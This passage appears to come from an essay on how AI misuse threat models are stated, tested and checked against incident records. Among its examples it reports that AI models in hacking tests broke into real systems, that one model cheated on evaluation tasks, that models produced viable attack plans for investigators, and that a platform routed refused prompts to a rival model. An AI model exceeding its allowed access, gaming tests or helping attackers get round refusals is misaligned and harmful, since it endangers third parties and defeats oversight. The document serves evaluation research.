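METR had more access when it reviewed the part on automated research, which was also the subject of its critical review in May. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could accept one conclusion and question the other because Anthropic had stated its threshold separately from its overall judgment.

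### A one-page template

Most evaluations don't need an argument as long as Anthropic's. An evaluator could state the main assumptions behind a single test on one page, ideally before running it. The table below does this for the chemical and biological part of *FUSE*, which tested 12 commercial models. *FUSE* is a good example because it already describes in some detail the attacker it assumes and what it excludes.

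| Entry | What the evaluator should state | The entry for *FUSE* |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who would cause the harm, with what skills and resources | Someone with general scientific knowledge but no expertise in the field and no laboratory, who can question a commercial model repeatedly |
| Pathway | The steps to harm, and where AI helps | Learn hazardous facts, get past the model's refusals, and obtain usable instructions |
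| Bottleneck | The step that most limits success, and the evidence for it | Not in the stated threat model. Without a laboratory, it is probably the physical work, which the test does not cover |
| Baseline | What the actor could do without the model | Not in the stated threat model. The test compares the models with one another |
| Exclusions | Which actors, routes and abilities the test ignores | Agents that act alone for long periods, groups of agents, physical work, tampering with training data, and harm that actually occurs after release |
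| What would change the conclusion | A result or outside fact that would make the evaluator withdraw or narrow it | If experts disagreed with the AI judge that scored the answers, the scores would support only a narrower claim |

The two missing entries limit what a regulator can learn from the results. A model that gives more usable instructions than another is more dangerous by this measure, but without a baseline nobody can tell whether either model adds much danger. An evaluator who had to state the baseline would either compare the models with a search engine or admit that the test only ranks them.

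The last entry describes a check that *FUSE* carried out. Three experts scored a sample of the results, and the AI judge ranked those results in a broadly similar order. But on a 100-point scale, the judge scored the models' resistance to pressure 23.8 points higher than the experts did, which made the models look safer, and the harmfulness of their answers 18.4 points higher, which made them look more dangerous. *FUSE* concluded that the scores could be used to rank models but not to measure absolute risk.

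An evaluator who writes down the baseline and the deciding result after seeing the scores can easily choose ones that fit. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, presents the threat model and pathways before the evidence. That order doesn't show which the company settled first, but a dated page stating the assumptions would.

### The costs of openness

Publishing a threat model can help an attacker. In a threat model for a biological weapon, the bottleneck is probably the most sensitive entry, because an attacker could learn from it which problem to solve first. An attacker could also use the list of exclusions to find routes that nobody is guarding. Barnett and Thiergart accept that publication carries this risk, and would exempt details that could alert attackers to new threats.

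Companies can give outside reviewers the full text and publish a redacted version. In its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and text whose commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of publishing it. It promised to show the redacted text to an internal team and some outside reviewers, and to ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. This check is especially important for commercial secrets, because a company has an interest in exaggerating how much it needs to hide.

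Reviewers can also tell the public how much the missing material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. For its later study of automated research at Anthropic, where the company withheld most of the best evidence, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Neither disclosure gives an attacker anything useful, and together they show readers that the second study requires much more trust.

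If every row of the template has an entry, a busy official may also assume that someone has checked them all. In several hacking tests, Anthropic and its evaluation partner believed that the models had no internet access, and the models were told this. A configuration error had connected them to the open internet, and they broke into real systems in four incidents. An evaluator filling in the template for these tests would have written "no internet access" in good faith.

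Anthropic also needed more than one attempt to find out how often this had happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

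A safeguard can likewise be in place without covering all use of a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another disclosure in the August report, about the filters that are supposed to stop models from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic introduced the filters in May 2025, but they did not cover these contractor chats until April 2026, so it would have been wrong for eleven months to assume that they applied to all use of the models.

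Finally, stating assumptions takes time for writers and readers. The August report is 186 pages long. Anthropic published it a month after its cut-off date, and METR's review of the misalignment argument came out more than two months later, after Anthropic had released newer models. Shorter statements would help, especially if developers marked what had changed since the last version.

But developers could also fill in a short form by copying the previous one, and reviewers could approve it just as mechanically. A regulator could make this harder by having reviewers write their own entries for the bottleneck and the baseline before they see the developer's. The developer would then have to explain its choice wherever the entries differed.

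## Testing the assumptions behind an evaluation

When a reviewer and a developer disagree about the bottleneck, they need evidence from outside the test to settle it. That evidence may be expensive, so it makes sense to check first whether the disagreement affects the conclusion.

### Varying the guesses

A full sensitivity analysis gives every number behind a conclusion a plausible range and shows which ones could change the answer.

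In the hypothetical attack described earlier, AI raised a novice's chance of success by 1.25 percentage points and an expert's by 1.5. If 10,000 novices and 10 experts each make one attempt, the AI adds 125 expected successes among the novices and 0.15 among the experts. A developer would therefore probably design its tests and safeguards around novices.

But an expert might do far more damage. If an expert's success does 1,000 times the harm of a novice's, the weighted totals are 125 for novices and 150 for experts, and experts become the bigger concern. The order reverses at about 833 times the harm:

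harm ratio at which the order reverses = (novices × 1.25) / (experts × 1.5)

The table shows which group accounts for more of the added harm as the guesses change. There are always 10 experts, and one unit of harm is the harm caused by one successful novice.

| Number of novices | Expert success is 100 times as harmful | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Experts, 15 to 12.5 | Experts, 150 to 12.5 | Experts, 1,500 to 12.5 |
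| 10,000 | Novices, 125 to 15 | Experts, 150 to 125 | Experts, 1,500 to 125 |
| 100,000 | Novices, 1,250 to 15 | Novices, 1,250 to 150 | Experts, 1,500 to 1,250 |

The model is equally capable in all nine cases. The answer depends on two guesses: how many novices there are for each expert, and how much more harm an expert's attack would do than a novice's. Testing the model does not measure either quantity.

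History can rule out some guesses. Even without AI, 10,000 novices would be expected to succeed 25 times and 10 experts 2.7 times. If no such attack has ever been seen, either far fewer people try or the steps are much harder than assumed. This limits the total danger, but it doesn't settle which group matters more, because every comparison in the table would come out the same if only a thousandth as many people in each group tried.

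Sensitivity analysis also covers only the numbers someone has written down, so it would not reveal a fourth step or a different route to the same harm.

### From test scores to estimates of harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did a much larger calculation of this kind. Their team, led by SaferAI, modeled nine scenarios, from amateurs sending phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states. In each scenario,

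yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first used crime data, past cases and expert review to estimate each factor for attackers with no useful help from AI. They split the chance of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' methods. Estimators then judged how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given benchmark task. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew values from the estimators' ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage. A pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had tried the approach on one step, creating malware.

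Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, nine of whom took part, and asked each participant for 50 estimates, with a range and a reason for each. The experts then discussed their disagreements in a workshop and estimated again.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Probability estimates may have varied less partly because a probability can't exceed 1. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate without AI, apparently overlooking that estimate. Another gave the same answer for every benchmark task. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average should arguably have been less certain, but some barely adjusted their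 ranges.

To cover the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. In the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human estimates on average, but its quantities were up to 70 percent lower. These factors are multiplied together, so two estimates that are each 70 percent lower reduce the total to about one-eleventh. The human estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times the simulated ones in at least one case.

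The results suggested that the best models of October 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. This is weak evidence that AI usually helps attackers, because the team had excluded scenarios where it expected AI to make little difference. The largest increase was in phishing, which neither benchmark tests directly. The risk appeared to fall for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

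The exercise is still useful because experts who publish numbers can see exactly where they disagree. The largest disagreements here were about quantities, just as the number of attackers and the harm per success determined the result in the three-step example. Better data on how many people attempt attacks might therefore improve the estimate more than another hacking benchmark.

Biologists would find it harder to settle such disagreements. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts can consult decades of records of breaches and software flaws, while estimates for biological weapons depend much more on reasoning about attacks that have never occurred.

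### Rescoring under a rival threat model

If two people disagree about the whole threat model, evaluators can rescore the original test outputs by the other threat model's criteria. If the conclusion stays the same, the dispute matters less. METR did something similar when it counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating first as failure and then as success, and got very different time horizons.

Terrorism suits this method because people disagree about which attacks to expect. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give conventional attacks about as much weight as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (July 2026) expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses of AI. A model that was poor at virology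 but good at producing recruitment material would look fairly safe under the usual threat model but more worrying under the CSIS one.

Rescoring an existing test for a different threat model works only if the test collected relevant behavior. A virology exam doesn't measure whether a model can help plan a bombing, so a rival threat model often needs a new test. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes one by the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce viable plans for attacks, including mass-casualty bombings. But viable plans are evidence of uplift only if terrorists would have planned worse without AI.

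As with thresholds, it is better to settle the alternative scoring rule before the results come in.

### Trials aimed at the disputed step

When people disagree about one step in a threat model, they can test that step in a trial. Both sides should first agree on what results would change their minds. The laboratory trial with novices came close to this, because it tested whether practical work stops novices who have AI.

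In the three-step example, suppose the dispute is about step three, which novices complete 5 percent of the time. If participants had to start at step one, only 30 percent of those with AI and 5 percent of those without it would reach step three. The experimenters could instead start everyone at step three by giving them a harmless version of the product of step two. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would then have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 20 percent. To have the same chance of detecting a rise to 10 percent, it would need about 435 people in each group.

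The trial is worth running if a plausible result would change a decision. With 10,000 novices, 10 experts and a harm ratio of 1,000, experts account for slightly more of the added harm. If AI also raised novices' success at step three to 20 percent, it would add 575 expected novice successes instead of 125, and novices would become the larger concern. If the trial found no increase, experts would remain the larger concern.

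Starting every participant at step three could underestimate how often real attackers would finish, because novices who reach that step on their own are probably more able than the average participant. A trial with beginners also provides little evidence about state laboratories, and their staff are unlikely to volunteer for one.

### Dated predictions

Evaluators can use predictions to test assumptions that trials can't, such as who will choose to attack and which targets they will pick. They look for an event that is likely under one threat model but unlikely under a rival. They then publish the probability under each model, a deadline, and the source they will use to check whether the event happened.

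Suppose an event has an 80 percent chance under one threat model and a 30 percent chance under another. If the event happens, the odds in favor of the first model rise by a factor of 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7. If it doesn't happen, they fall by a factor of 3.5. Three such predictions, if independent and all correct, would multiply the odds by about 19. A prediction that is 90 percent likely under both models can't help anyone choose between them.

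In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, Stephen Casper and coauthors examine how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to the first major cyber, biological or chemical terror attack that AI makes possible. A pre-mortem assumes that a failure has already happened and works backward to its causes. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the attack may occur and two hypothetical scenarios.

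Threat models that include distributors and governments cover more than a developer does when it tests only its own model. But predictions about how an attack will occur are hard to score until one happens, and even then, a single attack could match a prediction by luck.

Evaluators also need predictions they can check within months. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that a record of accurate forecasts could justify some confidence in evaluators, but that no such record existed. They warned that models might become dangerous before evaluators had seen enough generations of them to build one.

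A pre-mortem can work in both directions, though people usually use it only to look for reasons to worry. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a prompt that has a forecaster imagine the consensus forecast was far too high, then far too low, and identify the false assumption each time. Similarly, an evaluator could imagine that a model rated safe had contributed to a disaster, then that a model held back as dangerous was harmless.

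### Comparing threat models with observed misuse

Evaluators can also check their threat models against records of how people already try to misuse AI models. Before looking at the records, they should write down who they expect to misuse a model and what help they expect those people to want.

Guru, Moix and Klein did part of this at Anthropic in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). They took 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, matched the users' activities to the ATT&CK catalog, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

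Their data bear on the earlier example of the insider at a power company, where the assumed bottleneck was moving from machine to machine. Only 54 of the accounts, or 6.5 percent, used Claude for this, while 560 used it to develop malware. This is weak evidence that the example focuses on the wrong step, because most of these attackers may never have got inside a network, or Claude may not yet have been much help once they did. The 54 accounts also had unusually high risk scores, so the step may be important even though few accounts used Claude for it.

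Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score, with a correlation of 0.28. The number of techniques an attacker used was about as weakly related to risk. The operation with the maximum score, a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because the attackers had Claude carry out and link many of the steps by itself, and the catalog had no category for that. Murray and colleagues built their scenarios from the same catalog, so their scenarios may also omit this kind of help.

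Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, several of which don't fit the usual threat models.

| Common assumption | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|
| Large, complex hacking campaigns need skilled teams | A hacktivist, various criminals and a state spy each sustained campaigns against many victims |
| The main biological danger is a novice making a known weapon | All five published cases involved working scientists, some of them studying new toxins |
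| The weapons that matter are weapons of mass destruction | Users worked on guided rockets, drone swarms and software for attacking air defenses |
| The AI does all of the deceiving in a fraud | A network of dating apps used over 4,700 AI characters, but paid people to make the video calls |

The biological cases exposed a gap in Anthropic's safeguards. The company had designed its filter mainly to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential. The filter did little to impede the two projects on venoms and toxins, which Anthropic says was by design. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and their research could also lead to new painkillers. Because a filter can't reliably tell what an expert intends, Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its models' strongest biological capabilities only to vetted users.

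These cases are good evidence that the novice threat model was too narrow. They are poor evidence that novices pose little danger, because Anthropic published the most notable and novel cases it had found, and a beginner whose request the filter blocked would be unlikely to be among them.

The conventional weapons cases support the argument in Breaking Defense. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed. Alongside the report, Anthropic developed new tests of whether models can locate people from small pieces of information and design drones that hit moving targets. A company that learned about weapons misuse only from its existing tests would have had little reason to build these new ones.

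### What incident records leave out

*People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, calls it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the attempts it describes. But a report on activity that a company detected and disrupted could hardly have included attempts the company missed or failed to stop.

Undetected cases can make a developer's misuse records unrepresentative. Suppose 100 novices and 100 state teams misuse a model, and the developer catches 80 percent of the novices but only 10 percent of the teams. Its records will contain eight novices for every team, and evaluators who copy that ratio into their threat model will badly underestimate the share of misuse that comes from states.

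Some misuse also takes place where the developer can't see it. After Anthropic banned one platform that served virologists, its operator regained access within days. The platform sent a competitor's model the prompts that Claude would refuse, so no single company's records would show everything the platform's users did. A surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service was built with Claude's help but ran on local models, so banning the account did not shut it down.

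Researchers can fill some gaps with other sources. Juelich, who also worked on the Belfer pre-mortem, interviewed former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, in 2025 and 2026. They said they had begun using AI years earlier. People can misremember or exaggerate, but interviews can reveal AI use that a company's filters miss.

Better detection can also make danger appear to grow. In the study by Guru and colleagues, the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. The researchers think attackers are using AI in riskier ways, but acknowledge that improved detection may explain part of the rise.

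If a danger causes one disaster per century on average, there is about a 90 percent chance that any given decade will pass without one. A few years of capable AI models without a disaster are therefore weak evidence that the danger is small, especially if the models became much more capable during that time.

Records also can't show what would have happened without safeguards. One researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's filters kept all of this work on its weakest class of models, and the company judged the help mostly clerical. This doesn't show that a stronger Claude model would have added little. The filters are one reason the recorded harm was small, so the small harm doesn't justify removing them.

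Developers can reduce this problem by counting blocked attempts and recording where the users go next. They could also give the blocked requests to a stronger model in a secure test and have experts judge how much its answers would have helped.

### Searching for routes nobody listed

All these methods work better when someone has already thought of the route to harm. To find routes it has missed, a company can ask an independent team to draw up its own list without seeing the company's.

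When two groups list pathways independently, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many pathways both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. Suppose a developer lists eight pathways and an independent team lists ten, with five in common. The estimated total is 8 × 10 / 5, or 16. The two groups found 13 between them, so about three are missing.

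The estimate is reliable only if the two groups are independent. If both had read the same papers and listed seven of the same pathways, the same calculation would put the number they missed near zero. Some pathways are also much harder to imagine than others, so the true number missing is higher than the estimate. Evaluators could improve the method by choosing people from different fields, such as a banker, a nurse and a former smuggler.

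*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes another division of labor. One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe that AI helps to cause. A separate group estimates how likely the catastrophe is within a given period and how much damage it would do. The writers can then include strange possibilities without having to defend how likely they are, and the estimators have no stake in the story. But a vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is, so the estimators should probably also read some undramatic ones.

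In open-ended exploration, investigators look at what people or models do without deciding in advance which pathway to look for. They sort the activity into groups, check whether each group fits an existing threat model, and write new threat models for the groups that don't. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have harmful uses.

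Investigators can't read everything, so they need some idea of where to look. If one conversation in a million reveals a new danger, someone who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1 percent chance of seeing one. Anthropic narrowed its search by specifying the kind of user but not the pathway. Another search could specify a dangerous material but not the kind of user, which might reveal people the first search would exclude.

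Evaluators can explore a model's behavior by reading test transcripts for actions that a score for solving the task doesn't record, such as the unauthorized attacks during the 2026 hacking tests. Reading transcripts takes much longer than collecting scores, and if evaluators use another AI model to do it, they have to check what that model overlooks.
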